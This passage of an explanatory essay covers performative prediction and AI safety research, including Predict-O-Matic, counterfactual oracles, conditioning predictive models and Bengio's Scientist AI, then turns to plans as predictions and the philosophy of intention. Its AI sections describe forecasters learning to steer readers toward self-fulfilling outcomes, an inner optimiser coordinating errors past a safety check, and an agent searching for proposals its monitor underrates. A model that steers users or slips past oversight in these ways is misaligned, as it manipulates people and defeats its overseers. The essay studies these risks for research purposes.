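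Ordinary retraining can produce stable forecasts. Suppose the newspaper starts by calling the shortage certain, sees that shortages follow 90 per cent of the time, and publishes 90 per cent. The chance then falls to 83 per cent, so it publishes that, and the chance falls to 78 per cent. Each round removes 30 per cent of the remaining distance to the stable forecast of two thirds. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and outcomes don't respond too sharply to the model. If any one of these conditions fails, it may never settle.

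The choice between the stable and the optimal model depends on what the loss represents. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, treat it as what the decision maker actually suffers. They point out that a stable model can be far from the best by that measure, and develop methods for finding the optimal one. Seeking the optimal model makes sense for a delivery firm that loses money whenever its arrival times are unpredictable, because it benefits when traffic becomes more regular. People buying petrol have no such interest in predictable shortages. People who want a forecast to help them decide what to do should ask for a stable one, because they can rely on the number.

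But a stable forecast can still be harmful to publish. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Three of its possible forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 per cent, match the probability of a run once readers have reacted to them. On the paper's figures, retraining that starts below 60 per cent ends at 10, and retraining that starts above it ends at 90. Publishing the 90 per cent forecast probably ruins the bank, but the Brier score gives no reason to prefer 10 per cent, since both have an expected loss of 0.09. The best-scoring report is that a run is certain, which has an expected loss of 0.054 even though it makes a run only about 95 per cent likely.

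A forecaster can also have a good record while influencing the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no feasible test can tell the predictions and outcomes apart.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

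Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, readers could react in a way that makes that forecast the only self-consistent one but lets another forecast score better. This is possible even when readers' reactions dampen the forecast's effect, as in the petrol example. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the chance that a best-scoring forecast is exactly self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

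The error does have a limit. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring report and the resulting chance is at most

L × |p − ½|,

where L is the most by which the chance can move for each unit of movement in the forecast. The report of 72 per cent reaches this limit, since 0.2 × 0.22 is 0.044. To see how large errors might be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear reactions for events with five possible results. Across the 948 cases that finished running, the average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. They describe this as a toy model, and nobody should read it as an estimate for real forecasts.

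With two outcomes, a designer who knows L can choose a rule that makes the error as small as she likes. But the rule must then punish the same small mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that it would be unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI trained in this way might also become much worse at predicting at probabilities where the rule punishes mistakes lightly. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation. He constructed a simple class of rules that does deter it, but in a model that includes audits.

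A related problem can arise when an adviser forecasts the results of several options but only the chosen one is tried. Suppose project A has a 60 per cent chance of success and project B has a 5 per cent chance, and a firm always picks the project with the higher forecast. If the adviser is honest, the firm picks A and her expected Brier loss is 0.24. If she says that A has no chance, the firm picks B and her expected loss is under 0.05. Nobody will discover that she was wrong about A. Chen and others have proposed that the decision maker sometimes choose at random, so that any forecast might be tested. The firm would then occasionally have to take on project B to keep its adviser honest.

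### Which kinds of training reward steering?

Even if a forecaster could score better by influencing the outcomes it predicts, it may never learn to do so in training. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores this through an imagined machine that learns to answer questions by predicting what people will observe. Its characters worry that the machine will learn to make its own predictions come true, although nobody asked it to do more than predict. The story is most useful as an argument about training, and the debate that followed clarified the argument's assumptions.

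John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, objected that the machine would have no reason to treat itself as special. It might model the thing people call Predict-O-Matic as it models everything else, without connecting it to its own output. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that training favours simple models. A machine that has learned both how to predict and how Predict-O-Matic behaves stores much the same information twice, so using one mechanism for both would be simpler. A follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, pointed out that the machine may not need to recognise itself. It is enough that its model of the world includes some predictor whose forecasts always come true, and that it keeps adjusting its own forecast until the result is plausible.

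Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, drew what seems the most important distinction. If a machine's predictions affect the data developers use to score it, training will tend to select models that find self-fulfilling predictions. He agreed that a machine probably won't behave this way if developers train it only on data it couldn't affect and then freeze it.

Treutlein and Hudson refine the distinction in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, arguing that the training method matters even when forecasts affect the data.

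| Method of training | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Fit the model to past data that it couldn't affect | Accuracy on those data |
| After each live outcome, adjust the forecast as if the outcome had been fixed | Self-consistent forecasts |
| Try different forecasts and repeat those that scored well | The highest score, including through influence |
| Try different learning methods and keep the one with the lowest live loss | The highest score, including through influence |

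The second and third methods differ only in what they hold constant. Suppose the newspaper's model forecasts a shortage with certainty and shortages follow 90 per cent of the time. If the adjustment takes those outcomes as given, it lowers the forecast, because 90 per cent would have fitted them better. Treutlein and Hudson call this a *stop-gradient*, since the calculation ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. A method that tries out forecasts and compares their scores takes this effect into account. Under that method, forecasting a shortage with certainty has the lowest average loss, 0.10. Policy gradients and Q-learning, two standard methods in reinforcement learning, work this way.

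Developers can optimise a forecaster's score without rewarding it for steering outcomes, provided that a forecast's effects on the outcome never count towards its score in training. They can still accidentally reward steering, for example by running several versions of a forecaster and keeping the one with the best live record, because that record includes the effects of its forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson add that the right incentives in training don't guarantee what a model will do in new situations.

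A system can also steer people without being rewarded for it. In the discussion beneath Maxwell's post, Demski imagined someone who asks the system what he will do and tends to do whatever it predicts. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the system learns the pattern, and its next predictions make him more regular still. Demski says the two effectively carry out an optimisation together, even though neither is searching for a self-fulfilling prediction.

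### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* is meant to break the link between a forecast and its effects. After the oracle writes down an answer, a random device occasionally hides it from everyone until the outcome is known, and the oracle is scored only when this happens. It can't tell in advance when that will be, so it should always give the answer that would score best if nobody read it.

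This machine still optimises its score in training and perhaps whenever it answers, but the new objective does not reward influencing people. If the machine actually pursues that objective, it has no reason to manipulate its readers, however capable it is.

The drawback is that the oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage is 30 per cent when the newspaper prints no forecast. The oracle then reports 30 per cent, and if the newspaper prints that, the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 41 per cent. The printed figure is 11 points too low because people have read it. Publishing a forecast would not change the chance of an earthquake, but it could change a share price, and that change could be most of what people wanted to know about. The oracle also learns slowly. If the device hides one answer in fifty, the oracle gets one score for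 every fifty questions, and its users go without an answer each time it is scored.

Armstrong's *backwards-facing oracle* avoids this last problem by adjusting to its average loss on past questions. Treutlein and Hudson show that it can only settle on self-consistent forecasts, so its answers describe the world in which people read them. However, it then matters which self-consistent forecast it settles on.

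### Conditioning a predictive model

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues instead suggest treating a language model as a predictor of the text one would observe in the world, and getting useful work from it by choosing which observations it takes as given. For example, given the title and opening page of a careful paper by a leading chemist, the model predicts the rest of the paper. Plans can be produced in a similar way, by taking a project's success as given.

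If developers fit a model only to existing text, training doesn't reward it for what happens after someone reads its output, and the optimisation ends with training. Users bring optimisation back if they search through prompts. Someone who tries a thousand prompts and keeps the output that impresses her most is using the best-of-n method that Gao and colleagues studied, with her own impression as the proxy.

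A second difficulty is whose writing the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model asked for very impressive text may predict what another AI would write, and that this AI might be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that people write 95 per cent of technical papers and AI systems write the rest, but one in a hundred AI papers reaches a certain standard, compared with one in ten thousand human papers. AI systems would then have written about 84 per cent of the papers of that standard. A model asked to continue such a paper should mostly imitate an AI, and if that AI pursues goals, an accurate imitation will also appear to pursue them. Users can reduce the risk by asking for less impressive text or by conditioning on facts that make a human author more likely, such as an early date, but either restriction gives up some of the ability that made the model useful.

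The model may also predict text that people will read, which brings back the earlier problem of several self-consistent predictions. Fitting the model to past data removes the reward for selecting among them but doesn't determine which one it will output.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025, partly in response to the fear that a model trained to imitate people will also imitate their goals. In its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit behind the project, describes a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the formal case for it.

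The design first changes the data so that claims are recorded along with their source. The system learns that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards, rather than learning the claim as a fact. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts. The *Predictor* then learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given all these records. It treats the truth of a recorded claim as a hidden variable that may help to explain why somebody made it. A user can therefore ask whether something is true, rather than what a person would say about it.

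Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of records and a starting assumption about which explanations are likely. Bengio and colleagues require this training to be *consequence-invariant*. The objective, the updates and the choice between versions of the Predictor must not depend on what happens, or what anyone expects or wants to happen, when people use its answers. Developers can include records of those consequences in the data for a later training run, but they can't use them as a reward signal in the current one. The requirement rules out the last two methods in the table and the common practice of keeping whichever version does best in live use.

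The Predictor can still reason about its own influence. It treats publishing an answer as an action and predicts what follows, for instance that printing a forecast of 50 per cent would make a petrol shortage 55 per cent likely. A separate program, the *Scaffold*, decides what to release, and looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = the Predictor's estimate, given that the system publishes q.

In the petrol example the Scaffold would publish two thirds. In the bank example it would have to choose between 10, 60 and 90 per cent, and Bengio and colleagues want that choice to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as safety. If no forecast satisfies the condition, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. It also uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a proposed answer is to cause specified harms, and withholds the answer if the added risk is too high.

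Scientist AI still involves optimisation. It fits the Predictor only during training, on a fixed dataset, and moves any choice between outcomes into code that people can read. When the Scaffold publishes 10 per cent because that keeps the bank open, it is steering readers towards an outcome. That is arguably better than letting chance or the Brier score determine the outcome, but someone has to write the criteria, which raises the same difficulties as specifying an objective.

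The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause a specified harm with more than a threshold probability even with the safety check in place:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. A Predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way to help a long, harmful scheme past the safety check, and very few of the possible patterns of error do this. They argue that C is also small,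 because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours such patterns.

The argument about R is fairly convincing for elaborate harms. The disagreement is mainly about C, because the theorem assumes a limit on it instead of deriving one. Critics of predictive AI fear that training will find dangerous goal-directed systems because these happen to predict well or are simple to encode, even if such systems are rare among random predictors. Hubinger argued similarly that a single mechanism for prediction and self-modelling would be simpler than two. If the critics are right, C could be very large even though nobody rewarded the system for its influence. Bengio and colleagues accept that an optimiser might arise inside the Predictor and give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that it would still have to produce coordinated errors,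 which they believe are rare.

The case is theoretical so far. Bengio and colleagues state what converting ordinary text into attributed claims must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it, and they leave open whether the guarantee still holds when several Predictors interact. They also exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and hazards that the data don't reveal. They suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on data in the new format to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. This wouldn't test the full design, in which the Predictor doesn't start from a language model, but it could give early evidence about whether separating claims from facts works in practice.

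Bengio and colleagues also expect people to use the Predictor to supervise other systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences of possible actions. The paper recommends combining such forecasts with independent verification and operational controls. The agent may have found the patch by searching for whatever scores highest on its own objective. The complete system is then an agent even if the Predictor isn't one. The harder the agent searches for proposals that pass, the more likely it is to find one whose danger the Predictor has underestimated.

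## What changes when a plan is treated as a prediction?

Most plans contain a forecast. A researcher who plans to build a device in four steps expects to take each step and expects it to work. She can try to make the four steps happen, which makes the plan her optimisation target, or she can treat them as her best guess about how the work will go and decide what to do today on some other basis. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth recommends the second approach for fields that nobody yet understands.

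### The doctor and the inventor

Wentworth's first example is an American high-school student who wants to be a doctor. Her plan is to get into college, study some biology and chemistry, get into medical school and complete her residency. At each stage she works towards the next, trying to make the plan come true. Wentworth thinks this probably works well for people who are sure they want to be doctors, because the path is standard and well known.

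He then imagines someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, a device that strengthens an electrical signal using a solid material instead of a vacuum tube. Nobody had built one, the theories of the time didn't work, and the first attempts failed because of wrong assumptions that were hard to identify. Almost the only thing she could safely predict was that there would be surprises. An inventor who chose one route and worked through its steps would probably have spent her time on the wrong steps.

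Wentworth would advise her to sketch several routes and look for *robust bottlenecks*, subproblems that hold up progress on many of them. In her place, he would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, even from strange materials. He would have looked for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them, and whenever he got an odd result, he would first have worked out which variables he had to control to reproduce it. He thinks this might have drawn attention to high-purity silicon, the impurities people deliberately add to it, and the surfaces where different materials meet. He chose these examples in hindsight, so they illustrate the advice but don't test it.

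The inventor can still have a *mainline plan*, or modal path, which is the course of events she thinks most likely given her own efforts. She revises it like any other forecast. If it is wrong, she loses less because she has been working on things that other routes also require. Wentworth gives this advice mainly because a subproblem that matters under many assumptions is more likely to matter under assumptions the inventor hasn't considered. Robust decision making tests each plan against many futures, whereas Wentworth looks for what many plans have in common.

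### Putting numbers on it

One commenter called Wentworth's essay very influential on their choice of what to work on, but a bit vague, and wanted a more general formulation and more examples. Wentworth gives no numbers, but a made-up case shows how the advice could work. Suppose exactly one of four plans will succeed, and each requires the inventor to solve two subproblems.

| Plan | Chance that it is the one that works | Subproblems |
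|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 and 4 |
| D | 0.1 | 2 and 4 |

Plan A is the mainline plan, although it is more likely to fail than to work. The chance that the inventor will need to solve a subproblem is the sum of the chances of the plans that include it. If she discovers that plan A can't work, the chances of B, C and D rise in proportion, to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17.

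| Subproblem | Chance of needing it at first | Chance once A is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

She will probably still need the result if she spent her first year on subproblem 1, but if she spent it on subproblem 2, she has probably wasted the year, even though both subproblems were part of her mainline plan.

The order matters only because she learns as she goes. Suppose she has time to solve just two subproblems. If she must choose both at the start, her best choice is the mainline plan, 1 and 2, which succeeds with probability 0.4. But if solving the first subproblem will show her which plan works, starting with 1 gives her a 0.9 chance of success, since she can then solve whatever else plan A, B or C requires. Starting with 2 gives her only a 0.5 chance. So Wentworth's advice is most useful when the planner discovers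 surprises early enough to respond to them.

These figures leave out how long each subproblem would take to solve. If subproblem 1 would take twenty years and the others a month each, the inventor might sensibly try plan D first, because it is the only one that avoids subproblem 1. Every plan may also require something that isn't a bottleneck. For example, her laboratory needs electricity, but a lack of it isn't holding her up.

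She is also still optimising. She picks subproblem 1, the option most likely to be useful, and then works to get it solved. Wentworth accepts this and calls the robust bottlenecks his optimisation targets. He moves the target from a whole plan to a part that many plans share, while the final goal is still a working amplifier. This makes the bottleneck a kind of proxy. A laboratory could keep improving its instruments long after doing so had stopped bringing the amplifier closer, much like the agent that stays at a stepping stone because its proxy rewards it for being there.

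### Wentworth's own test case

In late 2021 Wentworth published his plans for alignment research, which aimed at AI systems that pursue human values. After reading more recent work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he decided that a better target was probably *corrigibility*, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it, assuming this turns out to be a coherent idea. He kept most of his research agenda. Much of his effort had gone into understanding abstraction, or how a mind forms concepts such as "tree" that leave out most of the detail of the world, and he thought the new target required this too. He became slightly less interested in what form values take in different minds, and slightly more interested in the structures and algorithms those minds use to pursue them.

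This is better evidence than the story about 1940, because Wentworth chose his research before he knew that he would change his mind. But it shows only that he would choose much the same work again, not that abstraction is a bottleneck, and someone who has spent a long time on a problem has a motive to find that his new goal requires it too. Wentworth also offers some outside evidence: he expects more people to arrive at a robust bottleneck as their separate projects advance, and he reports that Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, two other alignment researchers, had recently reached the same group of problems. I would give this only some weight, because researchers who read each other's work can also converge because they share a mistake.

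A single planner has the same difficulty with her own list. The inventor's figure of 0.9 comes from the four plans she thought of. If they all use the same material, purifying it will look like a robust bottleneck, even though a plan based on another material would not require it. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the plan that works isn't on her list, and that only one in ten of the missing plans involves subproblem 1. Her chance of needing to solve it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. She can partly guard against this by asking people with quite different approaches how they would proceed. Fast prototypes and good instruments are also safer to work on than most bottlenecks, because they would help with many plans that nobody has thought of.

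### When commitment pays

Wentworth thinks his advice to work on robust bottlenecks usually has little downside even when the path is familiar, because a robust bottleneck is probably also a bottleneck in the plan someone would have followed anyway. For example, a student who plans to become a doctor might find that she dislikes medicine, or fail the medical school entrance exam. He suggests that she take a degree with wider uses than a pre-medical one, which should still leave her well placed to become a doctor.

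This seems too optimistic about well-marked paths. Any plan also has steps that few others share. A future doctor has to pass the entrance exam, which is no use to an engineer, and keeping engineering open takes time away from preparing for the exam. If the inventor were 95 per cent sure of plan A, she too would have little reason to prefer subproblem 1 to subproblem 2, because she would need both.

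The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a more general reason to commit to plans. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) writes that people are "planning creatures" who often settle on what they will do well before they do it, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive. Settling in advance lets them coordinate their actions over time and with other people, and so achieve complicated goals that they otherwise couldn't. He calls this ability "a kind of universal means" because it is useful for very different goals.

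A forecast alone can't settle what the inventor will do next. Once she has ruled out plan A, she is equally likely to need subproblems 3 and 4, so she can't use the figures in the table to choose which to tackle after subproblem 1. If she shares the laboratory with a colleague, each of them has to know what the other will do. When he orders equipment, he can rely on her saying "I'll take subproblem 3", but not on a 50 per cent chance that she will.

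Bratman also argues that intentions have to be consistent in a way that desires do not. He could rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Forecasts resemble desires in this respect, since the inventor can give some probability to each of four incompatible plans, but she can't intend to carry out all four.

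A researcher can still try more than one route. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. He tries to hit a target in each, but the machines are linked so that he can never hit both. Trying for both is reasonable because it raises his chance of hitting one. Yet he can't rationally intend to hit both, and he has no more reason to intend one than the other. He concludes that a person can hit a target intentionally without having intended to hit it, so long as she intended something. A researcher who explores two rival routes is in much the same position. She intends to try each but hasn't committed to either.

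### How firmly to hold a plan

Committing to a plan also reduces how much an agent has to deliberate. Deliberation takes time, during which the world may change and undermine the assumptions behind it, so an agent that recalculated the best action at every moment would fail to keep up with those changes. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) therefore proposes an agent whose plans limit its further reasoning. If it has decided to go to a meeting, it works out how to get there and ignores options that would make it miss the meeting.

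Plans have to be fairly stable to serve as predictions, and they should also be partial. An agent may decide to buy a book after a lecture without deciding which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. Spending all its cash at lunch would conflict with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but it needn't conflict with a plan just to buy the book. Fewer surprises can upset a plan that leaves such details open.

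The agent must also be able to revise its plans. Bratman and colleagues give it a *filter override*, the conditions under which it will reconsider a plan to weigh an option that conflicts with it. If the override is too sensitive, the agent keeps stopping to think and then carries on as before. If it isn't sensitive enough, the agent ignores options it would have preferred had it thought about them. The right setting depends on how much time and effort deliberation takes and how often important surprises occur.

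A planner can take a middle position between forcing a plan through and treating it only as a forecast. A planner who changed course on any relevant evidence, however slight, as a good forecaster changes her estimate, would finish very little. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) lists stability over time among the norms of rational planning, along with consistency and finding means to one's ends, and examines whether a planner who thought about these norms would continue to accept them.

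In Bratman's account, forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and moves the agent from thinking about goals to thinking about means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning gives reason to doubt these claims. This seems a fair challenge to his account of how minds work, but a weaker one to his practical point, because an agent that can always learn more still has to stop deliberating long enough to act.

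The inventor can accept Bratman's arguments without going back to treating plan A as her target, because they apply just as well to a bottleneck. Wentworth could hardly have made progress on abstraction if he had reconsidered the choice every morning, and other researchers could plan around his work because he stayed with it. Bratman and Wentworth differ more in what they would have a planner settle first. The agent in the bookshop example settles on an end before choosing the means, whereas Wentworth's inventor settles on a means, such as better instruments, before choosing which plan will use it. This makes sense because she knows she will need good instruments but doesn't know which design she will use them to build.

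### Plans as something to consult

Some researchers doubt that plans direct action as closely as this. *Plans and Situated Actions*, by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985), begins with a contrast that earlier anthropologists had drawn between European navigators and those of Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. The Trukese navigator starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course.

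Suchman argues that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, however carefully people plan it. Plans are necessarily vague, because nobody can anticipate the circumstances in which they will act. People use plans as resources for thinking about what to do, but the plans do not determine their actions. In a later book, quoted in Svein's (2023) lecture notes, she compares a plan to a map, which nobody would say controls a traveller's movements. Her evidence comes from watching people use a photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had assumed that users' actions follow from plans. She found that the machine's insensitivity to what was happening around it was a fundamental limitation.

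She also warns that people can always describe an action afterwards as if it had followed a rational plan. This is a reason to be cautious about Wentworth's hope that his targets will still look good in hindsight, since a researcher can often find some connection between his past work and his current goal. The test would be harder to pass by accident if he wrote down beforehand which changes of goal would make him drop a bottleneck.

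The computer scientists Philip Agre and David Chapman took up Suchman's ideas in their work on AI. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, criticise the practice of treating a plan as a program that a machine executes to the letter. They give four objections:

- Constructing such a plan can require an impossible amount of computation.
- Unpredictable events, including other people's actions, upset it.
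- A machine with no understanding of the task needs impractically detailed instructions.
- Somebody still has to work out which real street or block each word in the plan refers to.

Many systems of the time got around the second problem by making a new plan whenever the old one failed. Agre and Chapman object that such a system still treats the plan as an ideal history and tries to force the world to fit it. They liken this to steering a car only after it has hit something. Their objection is close to Wentworth's, but they also worry about missed opportunities. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen should notice one on a desk by the door, but a system that checks only for failure will miss it.

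Agre and Chapman built a program called Pengi to show how far an agent could get without plans. It plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Suppose no block is in line with a bee, but the penguin could kick one against another block so that it stops in line with the bee. A planning system would write down four steps: go to the left side of the first block, kick it, go to the top of it, and kick it at the bee. Pengi may well do the same four things, but it makes the last kick only because it can see that the block is now likely to hit the bee. If the bee moves away, Pengi has no plan to repair. Agre and Chapman say that Pengi plays a decent game, though it does silly things in situations they hadn't prepared it for. According to Chapman's reply to Matthew Ginsberg, Ginsberg objected that approaches of this kind are infeasible in general, because the number of situations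 an agent must be ready for grows too fast.

Agre and Chapman don't conclude that plans are useless. Agre wrote one sentence of directions from his flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away, and three people who didn't know the area followed it without difficulty. He told them to cross Essex Street, though it had no sign near the crossing, left out a detour around a fence, and trusted them to cope with rubbish on the pavement. They filled the gaps by looking around.

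This suggests a third use for a plan, besides target and forecast. Agre's sentence was a poor prediction of the walkers' movements, since it left out the fence and most of what they did, but it was an excellent plan because it gave them the few facts they couldn't see for themselves. Someone who judged plans only by their accuracy as predictions would undervalue this one, and might try to improve it by adding details the walkers didn't need.

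The comparison with long-term research is limited. Agre's walkers could see the hill and the next turning when they got there, and Pengi has access to the whole board. The inventor in 1940 couldn't see what came next, which is why Wentworth recommends building instruments that would let her see what was going on inside her materials. Agre and Chapman acknowledge that most activities are less hectic than their game and require more remembering, and that many require plans. A team that has to order materials a year in advance must settle some questions early, and it can use forecasts to choose which ones.

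## Can a plan be only a prediction if someone acts on it?

Wentworth advises researchers to treat their plans as forecasts and to aim at something else. A commenter on his essay objected that the distinction between forecast and aim does not hold for anyone who acts. For example, a student might expect to become a doctor largely because she is going to apply to medical school and study for the exam, so she is also using her prediction to make it come true.

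The inventor's choice between subproblems 3 and 4 supports the objection. She will probably work on whichever one she predicts she will work on, so she can't use accuracy to decide which to predict, just as accuracy couldn't settle which forecast to publish about the bank.

### How active inference plans

The commenter was drawing on *active inference*, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that living things keep surprise low, where surprise is high when they observe something improbable under their model of the world. They can change their beliefs to fit what they observe, or act so that what they observe fits their beliefs. As *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) explains, the theory treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. It models a walker who wants to stay dry as someone who expects to stay dry and would be surprised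 to get soaked.

In a simplified version, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It observes its surroundings.
2. It updates its beliefs about the world.
3. It gives each available plan a probability, which is higher the lower the plan's *expected free energy*.
4. It selects a plan using these probabilities, carries out the first action, and starts again.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, write the expected free energy of a plan as

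G = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

*Risk* is the KL divergence between the states the agent expects under the plan and the states it prefers. *Ambiguity* is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew what state it was in. *Novelty* is how much it expects to learn about fixed but unknown features of its world. The probability of a plan is then proportional to

(how likely the plan was beforehand) × exp(−G − C),

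where C is a cost for changing beliefs.

Nuijten and colleagues tested this on a simulated T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue off the direct route that showed which arm held the reward. Over 200 runs, an agent that minimised the full quantity always visited the cue first and always found the reward. Two versions without the terms for the value of information never visited the cue and found the reward in 48 and 52 per cent of runs, about as often as by guessing. In a larger task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It came across the information it needed on the way, and the full method did no better than the better of the other two, with both succeeding in 89 of 100 runs.

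The theory's mathematics separates expectations from preferences, although the theory calls both "beliefs". Risk measures the gap between them, and if they were the same, a plan would have no gap to close. So the theory still makes Wentworth's distinction, but in different terms. The student can change her expectation of getting into medical school when she sees her marks without changing her wish to get in. The commenter accepted Wentworth's practical advice and objected only to how he put it.

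Active inference is also a form of optimisation, since the agent minimises a quantity, but minimising it is different from maximising the chance of success. Suppose the agent's preferred distribution gives success a probability of 0.9. A plan that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a risk of zero, while one that always succeeds has a risk of about 0.11, because it doesn't match that distribution. As a description of living things, the theory has the same problem as Shah's utility functions, because someone who can choose an agent's preferences after watching it can make almost any behaviour fit.

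### Intending as a kind of believing

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about intention. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what goes into the basket. The two lists may be identical. But Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that if a list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes his list.

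A single plan can contain both intentions and predictions. For example, the inventor's plan might include an intention to buy silicon in March and a prediction that the sample will amplify a signal. If she hasn't bought the silicon by April, she should buy it. If she has bought it but it doesn't amplify the signal, she should change the plan.

Anscombe nevertheless thought that intention and knowledge were closely connected. She held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves. People usually express an intention as they would a fact, by saying "I'm going to do it". The philosopher Paul Grice noted that adding "but I might not" sounds odd. David Velleman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment".

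The philosophers Marušić and Schwenkler argue that intending to do something is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that you will do it. In *Intention as Belief*, Schwenkler gives the example of a speaker asked whether he will attend a conference. To answer, he considers the location, the topic and the inconvenience to his family, not evidence about his own habits. Once he decides to go, he books a hotel, which makes sense only if he believes he will go.

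An example from Philip Clark, one of their critics, helps show what "practical reasoning" adds. A boxer might believe that she will go down in the third round because she has never lasted three rounds against this opponent, or because a gambler has offered her money to lose. The prediction is the same in both cases, but a belief based on her record should change if she learns that her opponent is injured, while a decision based on the bribe should change if the gambler withdraws his offer.

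The main objection is that people can intend to do things they doubt they will do. In Donald Davidson's example, a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes may be making them intentionally without knowing whether he is succeeding. A forgetful person can also intend to post his bills on the way to work without believing he will.

One reply is that such people intend only to try. But a man who tries to make ten copies and makes six hasn't done what he intended, and the forgetful man may not even try. Schwenkler suggests that intentions often have unstated conditions, so that the speaker intends to attend the conference if the airlines are flying and his child isn't ill. This explains the conference case better than the bills, because "I'll post them unless I forget" commits the man to very little.

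Others propose that intention involves only partial belief, so forming an intention makes people more confident that they will act. Alonso (2020) presents this as an attempt to avoid the counterexamples while keeping the original view's attractions, including its explanation of how intentions help people coordinate. It seems right that deciding to post the bills should raise the man's confidence. But if his confidence rises only from 5 to 30 per cent, nobody else can rely on him, so partial belief explains coordination less well than full belief would.

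Grice raised a different problem. If someone believes she will do something simply because she has decided to do it, her belief looks like "licensed wishful thinking". Velleman and Gilbert Harman reply that a person may form a belief without prior evidence if she knows that forming it will make it true. Critics answer that this would also permit someone to believe he can leap across a chasm, provided that believing it would enable him to do so. Bratman objects to Velleman's account in particular. If people generally tend to fulfil their own expectations, he argues, someone who expects to trip over a step should be motivated to trip.

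Neither side treats an intention as an ordinary forecast. Even Marušić and Schwenkler hold that the belief involved in intending rests on reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what will happen anyway. The inventor can intend to run Monday's experiment while giving her mainline plan a 40 per cent chance of working. Her plan is merely a prediction where it concerns things she hasn't decided or can't control.

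### Conditioning on success

Engineers can also get a plan from a predictive model without giving the model an intention. They start with a model of what people usually do and how it turns out, assume that the goal has been reached, and infer which actions probably came before. This method is called *planning as inference*, and Nuijten and colleagues trace it to Attias (2003) and Toussaint and Storkey (2006).

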